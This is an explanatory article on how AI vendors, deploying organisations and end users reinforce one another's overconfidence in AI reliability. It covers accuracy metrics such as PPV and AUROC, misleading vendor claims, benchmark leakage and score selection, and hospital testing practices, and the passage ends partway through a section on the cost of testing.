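# Mutual Overconfidence Loops Between AI Vendors, Deployers and End Users

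## The three parties and the measures of reliability

In an overconfidence loop, the company selling an AI system, the organisation buying it and the people using it each treat the others' confidence as evidence that the system works. All three can then keep overestimating the system's reliability without anyone having measured it in the setting where it is used.

For example, a hospital buys software to warn nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital picks the product largely on an accuracy score in the vendor's documentation. The nurses act on the alerts because they assume the hospital checked the product first. The vendor then names the hospital as a customer on its website, and the next hospital's purchasing committee reads the page.

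That hospital is invented, but each step has a real counterpart. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records with about 41% of the inpatient market, lists accuracy scores for its prediction models in its documentation. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) quotes a senior cancer nurse who would trust a tool if the hospital vouched for it, and who added, "I cannot independently evaluate an algorithm." Epic (2019) advertised a 20% fall in mortality at Lee Health in Florida, where clinicians used one of its models to spot sepsis early, and offered the same program to new customers. The Lee Health figure reflects the combined effect of an alert,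 a treatment protocol and a checklist over several years, so it is weak evidence of how often the alerts were right.

Patients can borrow confidence from their doctor or from an AI tool within a single consultation. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 Dutch cardiologists and 20 patients about an algorithm for ruling out heart disease. Five of the cardiologists thought it important that colleagues trusted and used the tool. Eight patients would trust it as long as their doctor did, and a few said the tool could help them trust the doctor's diagnosis. Ten of the 11 cardiologists also wanted proof that the algorithm was valid, so they did not intend to rely on each other's confidence alone.

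### Vendor, deployer and end user

The vendor is the company that builds or sells the AI system and makes claims about it. The deployer is the organisation, such as a hospital, law firm or employer, that buys the system and puts it into use. The end user is the person who acts on the output, such as the nurse who answers the alert, the lawyer who files the brief or the recruiter who rejects the applicant.

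The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions, uses "provider" for the vendor and defines a deployer as any person or body using a system under its own authority, except for purely personal use. It has no separate term for end users such as nurses or recruiters. The difference between deployer and end user still matters, because the deployer chooses the system and the end user usually does not. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) describes clinicians who rarely have a say in procurement and seldom see a tool's validation data, yet remain the licensed professionals who must follow or override the tool.

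One firm can hold two roles. A software company that builds a legal research assistant on another company's language model is both a vendor to law firms and a customer of the model's developer. Such a company, a "downstream provider" under the AI Act, receives one set of accuracy claims and issues another, which may rest on the first. A hospital that writes its own prediction tool is both vendor and deployer, and a lawyer in solo practice who subscribes to a research tool is both deployer and end user. For this reason, Steptoe's *Who will the EU AI Act apply to?* advises organisations to work out their role separately for each system.

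### Reliability

Reliability is how often a system is right on a stated task, for a stated population, under the conditions of actual use. The number is meaningless without all three qualifications. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, adopts an engineering definition with the same structure: the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and "under given conditions".

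A difference in patient population alone can greatly change a tool's measured accuracy. Epic's Deterioration Index estimates which inpatients are about to become critically ill. Such tools are usually scored by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic's own figures average 0.80 across three sites, and Patel and colleagues got 0.79 when they pooled the independent tests, so the vendor's claim is accurate on average. But individual results range from 0.85 at one hospital in a Yale New Haven study, through 0.72 at another in the same study, down to 0.63 in a group of 500 COVID-19 patients. A buyer who relies on the 0.80 average may therefore badly misjudge how the tool will perform on its own wards.

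Conditions of use include the rest of the system around the model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who accepts it. The repair is wrong even though no component has obviously broken. Pan, Hong and Xie argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence. That evidence may no longer apply once someone changes the model, the prompt, the tools or the workflow, so a score from last year's version may not describe the current system.

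This is also why a benchmark result, meaning a score on a fixed set of test cases, does not measure reliability in use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adds that an average does not show how failures are distributed. Two AI agents could each succeed 80% of the time, one by always completing the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always failing the other 20, and the other by having an 80% chance on every task, every time. The paper measures consistency by computing (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the success rate over repeated runs, and averaging over tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.36. Users can learn which tasks the first agent fails and stop giving it those, but they have to check everything the second one does. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency and related properties had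 improved much less than accuracy had. Their definition of reliability covers more than how often output is correct, but vendors' scores usually describe that frequency, and buyers usually think it is what they are getting.

### Overconfidence, trust and reliance

Overconfidence is the gap between believed and actual reliability:

overconfidence = believed reliability − actual reliability

If a nurse expects 60 of every 100 alerts to be right and 13 are, the gap is 47 percentage points. Few people have an exact number in mind, but their expectations imply one. The expected and actual rates have to measure the same thing in the same place, and much overconfidence begins when someone uses a figure for one thing as if it measured another.

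Researchers on automation commonly follow John Lee and Katrina See in treating trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour that an observer can record, a distinction that *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) applies to AI systems. A nurse may doubt an alert but follow it because the protocol requires it, or trust the tool but miss an alert because the ward is short of staff. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, so identifying either requires knowing whether the advice was correct. Causes of over-reliance include overconfidence, habit, time pressure and automation bias (the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence). High trust is not a mistake if the system's reliability justifies it.

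A manager can be optimistic about AI in general and still be realistic about the product on offer. *Decision support systems for antibiotic prescription in hospitals* surveyed 118 hospital managers and found that 95% agreed at least moderately that AI-based decision support can have a positive impact. Clinicians seem more guarded about accuracy. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, only 47% agreed that AI systems provide reliable and accurate insights. Neither survey measured overconfidence, because neither compared opinions with the performance of a particular tool.

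The gap can also be negative, and underconfidence does harm too. Staff who receive too many alerts ignore them or switch them off, and so lose any benefit the tool had, such as the 18% fall in hospital deaths from sepsis that Scientific American reported with one algorithm. Abdelqader and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which doctors with access to a language model diagnosed no better than doctors using conventional resources, although the model on its own beat both groups. The doctors may have discounted correct answers, asked the model poor questions, or both, and the result alone does not distinguish between these explanations. Teaching users to distrust AI in general would replace overconfidence with underconfidence.

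### Four measures and a worked example

Most accuracy claims about alert tools depend on four numbers. **Sensitivity** is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags. **Specificity** is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. **Positive predictive value** (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct. The fourth number is the **threshold**, the score above which the tool raises an alert, and the other three depend on it. With a lower threshold, the tool flags more people who have the disease and more who don't.

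The fourth measure, **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that the tool ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it.

Suppose a hospital runs a tool on 1,000 patients, 40 of whom have the disease. The tool has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 83%, so it flags 24 of the 40 sick patients (60%) and about 163 of the 960 others (17%).

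| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Does not have it | 163 | 797 | 960 |
| Total | 187 | 813 | 1,000 |

Of 187 alerts, 24 are correct, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is about 13%. A nurse who answers every alert will check roughly eight patients to find each one who has the disease, and will get no alert for 16 others who have it.

The low PPV comes mostly from the rarity of the disease, as the general formula makes plain. Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease:

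PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With the same tool, raising the prevalence from 4% to 20% raises the PPV to 47%. In a test set where half the patients are sick, the PPV reaches 78%. A vendor who tests on such a set and a hospital that deploys on an ordinary ward can therefore report very different shares of correct alerts from identical software. Even an excellent test has a low PPV when prevalence is low enough. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) describes an 18-year-old blood donor who tested positive for HIV on a test with nearly 100% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity. Her chance of infection was still only about 4%, because so few people like her had the virus.

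AUROC does not account for prevalence, which is sensible when the people evaluating a test cannot know who will take it. But hospital alerts are for events known to be rare, and Romero-Brufau and colleagues warn that in this setting AUROC can offer "misleading reassurance". They compare two sample tools. The first has an AUROC of 0.93 and, at a threshold that catches 85% of cases, produces 16 alerts a day per 100 patients, of which about one in nine is correct. The second has an AUROC of 0.88 and, at a threshold that catches 70% of cases, produces six alerts a day per 100 patients, of which about one in three is correct. A committee that ranked the tools by AUROC would choose the first, even though ward staff are more likely to end up ignoring it. Pinker (2018), in *Reporting accuracy of rare event classifiers*, raised a similar doubt about a system that predicted death within 24 hours with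 an AUROC of 95%. Pinker writes that the literature generally regards this as good performance, but that its meaning for a clinician is unclear.

The threshold matters just as much. With a threshold of 41 in the Yale New Haven study, the Deterioration Index caught half of the patients who deteriorated, and 6% of its alerts were correct. With a threshold of 54, it caught 24% of those patients, and 14% of its alerts were correct. The AUROC was 0.80 in both cases because the tool had not changed.

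A tool with a low PPV can still be useful. Eight quick bedside checks may be worthwhile if they catch one patient who might otherwise die, and Romero-Brufau and colleagues accept a PPV below 50% for alerts of this kind. They ask that buyers see sensitivity alongside either PPV or the expected number of alerts, so that buyers know the workload before they agree to it.

Sales material is under no such discipline. For the tool in the worked example, a vendor could truthfully quote a specificity of 83%. It could add that when the tool gives no alert, it is right 98% of the time (797 of 813 patients), though this is less impressive than it sounds because 96% of the patients were healthy to begin with. It could probably also quote an AUROC of about 0.80, which matches this sensitivity and specificity if the scores of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width. A critic could just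 as truthfully say that the tool misses 40% of cases and that 87% of its alerts are false.

Listeners infer other measures of reliability from the one they are given. A doctor in *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage Program* recalled a briefing in which the tool's sensitivity "was quite high", and concluded that an X-ray reported as normal was most likely normal. She may well have been right, but that depends on how many of her patients had abnormal X-rays as well as on the sensitivity. The same kind of inference can be badly wrong for alerts. A nurse who hears an accurate figure of "83%" and mistakes it for the share of alerts that are correct overestimates that share by 70 percentage points.

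## Vendors' accuracy claims

A vendor can lead buyers to overestimate a product without publishing a false figure. Every accuracy figure comes from a particular test, and buyers need to know which cases, metric and threshold the test used, what it counted as an error, who ran it and which version of the product it covered. Vendors can fit these details in a fact sheet, but an advertisement often has room for only one number.

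### The elements of an accuracy claim

Suppose a company advertises its software for finding fractures in X-rays as "95% accurate", and the software did score 95% in the company's tests. The table shows how the figure could still mislead a buyer who doesn't know the details.

| Element | Detail missing from the advertisement | What a buyer may wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | All the images were sharp and came from one teaching hospital | The software does as well on blurred images from a busy emergency department |
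| Metric | 95% is the share of all images that the software classified correctly, and only 5% of the images showed a fracture | The software finds 95% of fractures (software that never flagged anything would also score 95%) |
| Threshold | The software reached 95% sensitivity at a low threshold and 95% specificity at a high one | It achieves both at once |
| Definition of an error | A flag counted as correct if the image showed any fracture, even in a different bone | The fracture is where the software marked it |
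| Tester | The company's own staff settled doubtful cases after seeing the software's answers | Independent radiologists decided what was correct |
| Version | The company tested a slower version than the one it sells | The tested software is the product |

Buyers may also want to know who paid for a test. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a set of unpublished maths problems curated by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had apparently told Epoch AI not to disclose the funding until the day OpenAI unveiled its o3 model. The model scored just over 25% on the benchmark, while models such as GPT-4 scored less than 2%. People who believed that the benchmark had no connection to OpenAI may have given the score more weight than they otherwise would have, though the funding doesn't make the score wrong.

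### Unrepresentative and leaked test cases

Workado, a US company, sold software for telling whether a person or an AI program had written a text. According to the Federal Register (2025), Workado claimed the software was over 98% accurate on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in a 2025 complaint that independent testing had found the software 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time if people had written half of the texts.

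The FTC traced the gap to the training data. Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025) reports that the complaint alleged Workado had trained the tool only on academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT, while telling customers that the material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. If so, Workado made a false claim about its training data. But an honest vendor could create a similar gap by testing a detector on abstracts and then selling it to people who check blog posts.

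Workado settled with the FTC, which approved the final order on August 28, 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may no longer advertise the accuracy of its detection products unless it has what the FTC calls "competent and reliable evidence" that they are as accurate as it claims.

Many published benchmarks also use test cases that differ from real work. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability the benchmark targets. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and at least 27% relied wholly or partly on cases chosen because they were easy to get. The paper gives the example of questions from a maths exam that bans calculators. Examiners choose numbers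 that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score does not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A benchmark without such evidence may still be good, and the papers, which date from 2018 to 2024, are academic work rather than advertising. But when a vendor quotes a score from a weak benchmark, the accuracy claim the buyer receives has the same weakness.

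Test questions and their answers can also leak into the text that language models learn from. A model that has seen an answer can repeat it, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new questions. Reusing old exam questions, as many of the benchmarks in the review did, makes this more likely. One defence is to keep the test secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the organisers of the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks report leading scores only on private and semi-private sets of tasks.

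A model can also score higher on a test by training on similar questions, without seeing the test itself. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. They trained models with different shares of Arena data in the mix and scored them on ArenaHard, a test set that closely tracks the site's rankings. When the share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the models improved little on other tasks.

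A buyer can look for this pattern by comparing several benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a 2026 paper, points out that if several maths benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should largely agree. A model that leads on one maths benchmark but is average on the rest has probably learned something specific to that benchmark.

### Choosing the best of many results

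Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Even if each test was fair, publishing the highest score as if it were the only one biases the result.

To measure the effect, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model without telling the site's organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. On the site's Elo-style scale, a model with a 17-point lead is expected to win about 52 of every 100 votes, so the practical difference is tiny even if it moves a model up several places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

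The expected gain from luck alone is easy to estimate. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is about 11 points. If the errors also follow a bell curve, then:

expected best score = true score + *c* × standard error

Here *c* rises with the number of tries, from 0.56 for two to 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. A company that entered 27 identical copies could expect its best score to be about 22 points too high. If the versions differed in quality, their scores would spread more widely and the best score would be higher still, but part of that gain would be real. A company could remove the effect of luck by testing the winner again on new votes and publishing the second score.

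It is less clear how much companies gained in practice. Singh and colleagues had no access to the scores of Meta's private versions. They also ran a simulation, but the paper gives its result as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and has its own models on the site, as the paper acknowledges. The experiment with identical copies is more convincing, because any difference between their scores had to come from chance.

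Vendors also choose which results to report when they test a single model under several conditions. OpenAI's launch post for its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 carried the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", where effort means how much reasoning the model does before it answers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post and found that five metrics had changed within hours. The model's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. The score listed for a rival Anthropic model on a maths benchmark fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%.

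OpenAI said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate of how available models perform. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift just before a launch because the model and the test settings are still changing. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious, saying that companies can rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers for marketing.

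Reuel and Hardy also noticed that OpenAI's technical document for the model omitted the number of questions in the hallucination test. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how much of the change was noise. With 500 questions, a rate of 4.2% would mean 21 errors, with a margin of error of nearly two percentage points either way. With 5,000 questions, the margin would be about half a point, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce a drop to 2%.

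### Narrow definitions of error

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company backed by health systems, sells software that drafts clinical summaries from patients' records. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, at least four major Texas hospitals used the software, and the company had recently announced generating more than 5.4 million inpatient summaries. The company's website advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 (Troutman Pepper, 2024), which is the same limit.

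In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company. His investigators had concluded that the metrics were likely inaccurate and may have misled hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety (Becker's Hospital Review, *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*). His office alleged that the claims may have violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims*, 2024).

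Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also said that Paxton's press release misrepresented the settlement. The settlement did not establish whether the advertised rate was true, because it was an assurance of voluntary compliance, in which a company promises to follow certain rules without admitting that it broke the law.

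Pieces' main promise was to disclose clearly in its advertising what its accuracy metrics mean, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that the company can instead have an outside auditor substantiate its claims. Pieces also agreed to make sure hospital staff know how far they should rely on the software, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*. The agreement lasts five years, although Pieces said the attorney general could rescind it on request after one.

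An advertised rate of "severe" errors excludes an unknown number of other errors. A summary might give the wrong date for an operation or leave out an allergy, and a buyer cannot tell from the rate whether either would count. The unit also matters. If a typical summary contains 50 statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements is one per 2,000 summaries, or 2,700 errors in 5.4 million summaries. At one per 100,000 summaries, there would be 54.

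Even with a clear definition, such a low rate takes a great deal of checking to establish. Suppose that reviewers check *n* outputs picked at random and find no severe errors. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To say with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the vendor needs that chance to be 5% or less:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

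To show that the rate of severe errors is probably below 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes per summary, this would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. If the reviewers found one severe error, they would need to check about 474,000 summaries. If they found none but missed half of the severe errors, they would need to check 600,000. Finding no severe errors in 1,000 summaries would only show that the rate is probably below 1 in 333.

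Pieces had certainly produced enough summaries for such a test. Software could do much of the checking, but the vendor would then have to measure how often the software misses a severe error. Vendors have marketed legal research tools as "hallucination-free", which literally means a hallucination rate of zero, and no finite number of clean outputs can prove that.

### Differences between the test set-up and the product

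OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out, the model scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these results from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark. Both scores depend on how many moves the model needed as well as how many games it solved.

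The difference lies in the harness, the software that passes information to a model and manages its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the harness's effect on the previous version of the model, which scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. With the adapted harness, the model scored 96.7% even on the lowest reasoning setting.

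Many readers saw only the higher score. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 99.9% without mentioning the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including The Next Web, compared that figure with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both numbers were correct, but the comparison was misleading because the earlier model had used the standard harness. When both models used that harness, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still enormous.

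OpenAI has a reasonable argument for the adapted harness. It had already objected to the 7.8% score because the standard harness threw away the model's reasoning after every action, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. On this view, this handicaps a model in a way that a sensible customer would not. ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons between companies require a common set-up, and it now publishes both scores.

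The relevant score depends on what the buyer will use. The Next Web points out that any developer can use the features in the adapted harness, so a company that builds them into its own software has reason to look at the higher score. A law firm that buys a finished product built on the same model may not know whether the product uses those features. Neither score measures reliability at legal work.

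In other cases, customers could not buy what the vendor had tested. When OpenAI revised its launch post, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI told Forlini that the higher figure came from a reasoning level it did not sell for that model, and that it was looking into changing the number back. In 2025, reports said that Meta had published Llama 4 scores from an internal version of the model. Meta denied inflating its scores, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said that the company had "fudged" the results.

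### Accurate claims and flawed answer keys

Vendors have good reasons to test their products honestly. They need accurate results to know whether a new version is better than the last, and a customer who discovers that a claim was false may cancel the contract or sue. Honest vendors also lose sales to dishonest ones. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* reports that Chris Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said of Workado that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate providers to reach customers. Vendors have less reason to test honestly when customers cannot find out how often a product is wrong.

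Some claims hold up when outsiders test them. ARC Prize's own test of GPT-6 Astra matched the 99.9% OpenAI advertised, but only with the adapted harness. Independent tests, taken together, also confirmed the average score Epic reported for its Deterioration Index.

A test can understate a system's accuracy if the answer key contains mistakes. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. At first they marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems it had solved. They then rechecked the answers with the experts who had supplied the problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the corrections, the model had 49 of 50 right.

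OpenAI did not run this test, and one of the test's two coordinators works at Google DeepMind, a competitor, so the result is good independent evidence of the model's ability to do such calculations. Correcting the answer key this way can introduce a small bias, because if researchers recheck only the answers that a model appears to get wrong, the score can go up but not down. That probably made little difference here, since a model could hardly match the numerical answers by luck. The test's small size is a bigger limitation. With 50 problems and a single run, a score of 49 is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 89%.

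## Why organisations buy without testing

A buyer who doubts a vendor's accuracy figure can run the product on its own cases before relying on it. Many organisations skip this step. Some lack the staff, some would spend more on the test than they could expect to save, and some receive the product as part of software they already own. The best figures on how often buyers test come from US hospitals, which the American Hospital Association (AHA) surveys every year about their technology.

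### What hospitals report

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals in the 2025 survey. They found that 81% used AI of some kind and 77% used generative AI, most often to draft notes from recordings of consultations. Use of generative AI tools built into hospitals' electronic records roughly doubled, from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025.

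Testing has also become more common, at least for predictive models such as those that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,562 hospitals that answered the survey in 2023, 2024 or both. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reported lower rates among 2,174 hospitals in the 2024 survey, probably because the two studies counted different sets of model users.

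| Hospitals that did this for most or all of their predictive models | 2023, Huang and colleagues | 2024, Huang and colleagues | 2024, Everson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% | 65.6% |
| Evaluated bias | 45% | 56.9% | 52.9% |
| Monitored after launch | no figure | 58.1% | 53.3% |

In the second analysis, 47% of hospitals with predictive models did all three, and 33% did none of the three for most of their models.

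These rates may be too high. The person who answers is usually the chief information officer, who may have helped choose the tools and may not want to admit that nobody checked them. About 45% of hospitals did not respond, and those tended to be small, rural or independent. Huang and colleagues weighted the results to correct for such differences, but not for any the survey didn't record. The question also concerned models already in use, so a hospital that tested a model a year after buying it counts as having tested. The answers also give no rate for the generative tools that have spread fastest.

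Hospitals also decide for themselves what counts as an evaluation. In 2024 Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, said he did not believe a single US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical care, according to Becker's Hospital Review (2025). Califf was concerned with whether a tool improves patients' health. A hospital that compared a month of alerts with patients' records could honestly report an accuracy check without having tested whether the tool improved anyone's health.

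### Pressure to adopt

Some executives openly say they fear being left behind. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Inside CIOs' realistic view of AI*, Edward Maule, chief information officer of Advocare in New Jersey, said that many AI products "do not deliver on their promises", but that organisations which stop chasing AI for that reason will regret it. He argued that the tools will soon be worth the money and that buyers should be ready for them. In the same publication's *AI regrets?*, Muhammad Siddiqui of Reid Health in Indiana regretted that his organisation had pursued ideas that sounded interesting before fully defining the problem. Dyrda (2026), in *Health systems invest billions in AI but clinical leaders aren't sold*, reported a similar complaint from senior doctors and nurses, who said that investment was outpacing strategic discipline.

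Such remarks show that the pressure exists, but not how many buyers feel it or whether those buyers test less. If the pressure came mainly from rival hospitals, AI should be more common where many hospitals compete for the same patients. In *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, Chen and Yan (2026) expected to find this pattern in the 2025 survey but did not. They measured competition by squaring each hospital's share of local admissions, adding the squares and multiplying by 10,000. Ten equal hospitals score 1,000 and four score 2,500.

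Chen and Yan's study gives little support to the idea that hospitals buy AI because nearby hospitals have it. After adjusting for other differences, they found that hospitals in less competitive markets (scores above 1,800) were 0.2 percentage points more likely to use generative AI than those in markets scoring below 1,000 (95% confidence interval −4.9 to 5.2). On a stricter measure, which required generative tools both inside and outside the records system, hospitals with less competition were 6.7 percentage points more likely to qualify. However, admissions may be a poor guide to competition for outpatients, and the study did not cover pressure from boards or from doctors who want help with their notes.

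### Copying of peers

Everson and colleagues suggest that imitation partly explains the rapid spread of generative AI, but they did not test this. On Chen and Yan's stricter measure, hospitals that belong to a health system are 31 to 40 percentage points more likely to use AI than independent ones. Imitation within the system could contribute to that gap, but so could shared technical staff or a head office that buys for every member.

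Copying is easier to observe in city government. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees involved in buying or governing technology in seven US cities, most of them large. A city can "piggyback" on a contract that a vendor has already signed with another government, often without renegotiating the terms. The city may copy the purchase to avoid running a tender, rather than because it trusts the other government's judgement.

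Following an earlier buyer is reasonable if that buyer tested the product, but in the 2024 hospital survey, the most thorough evaluators were often not the first to buy. Everson and colleagues compared hospitals that already used generative AI with hospitals that planned to within a year. Hospitals that had done all three kinds of evaluation on most of their predictive models were 12 percentage points less likely to be already using generative AI than those that had done only one. Hospitals that had done none were also less likely to be early users.

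### Bundling with software already in use

Hospitals that used Epic's records software were 21 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than other hospitals, and 20 points more likely to use generative AI. Richwine and colleagues adjusted these estimates for hospital size, ownership, finances, health-system membership and other factors. Records suppliers have the clearest advantage in tools that work inside the record. Of the hospitals that used AI to write messages to patients, 77% relied solely on their records supplier. Of those that used patient-facing chatbots, which need less access to the record, 83% relied solely on other sources.

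Convenience can decide a purchase late in the process. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25* reports that MUSC Health in South Carolina planned to use a small vendor's tool for denied insurance claims, but switched to Epic's version at the last moment because it had come out sooner. HFMA's *Why hospitals and health systems are trimming vendors from their AI roster* (2026) describes Epic's tools as an alternative to adding another vendor.

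Sometimes an organisation gets AI without buying it. Johnson and colleagues heard about vendors that added AI to software a city already had under contract, and six interviewees described features they struggled to switch off. One city stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker, but a city cannot give up its main office software as easily. Hospitals may lose track of what they have. In Huang and colleagues' data, the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their predictive models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024.

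The evidence that bundling goes with more adoption is therefore strong. Hospitals may also test bundled tools less, since nobody has to make a case for buying them, but these surveys did not compare testing rates for bundled and separate products.

### The cost and skill of testing

The cities' usual software reviews covered security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems. They did not normally check whether a system's predictions were valid, because buyers of ordinary software tend to assume that it does what its programmers intended. In one recent chatbot purchase, the risk of false answers never came up in the conversation with the vendor.

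Even buyers who knew what to ask vendors could struggle to get or interpret an answer. Jennifer (a pseudonym), a privacy specialist, said her department could request a statistic such as R-squared, which measures how closely predictions fit the data, but did not know what value would be good enough. Vendors tested on their own private datasets, so their figures were hard to compare. Three interviewees said vendors had refused to break down accuracy by demographic group. One city wanted to check whether its gunshot detection system still worked, but the vendor provided neither results nor guidance, so the city had to devise its own measures.

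*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of algorithms at a public employment agency, argues that a deployer may lack the information it needs to govern someone else's system if there are no clear requirements at the time of purchase. Law firms have had a similar problem. At a 2025 meeting, law librarians discussed figures such as the 94.7% accuracy claimed by the legal AI company Paxton, and described the studies behind them as "scorecards" that vendors had made for themselves (LawNext, *At Law Librarians Annual Meeting Panel Tackles the Challenge of Benchmarking AI*, 2025).

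### A test that nobody pays for

Even a buyer with the necessary skill may reasonably decide that a test costs too much. The value of a test to the buyer is roughly:

value of test = chance that the tool is bad × loss the buyer avoids by finding out

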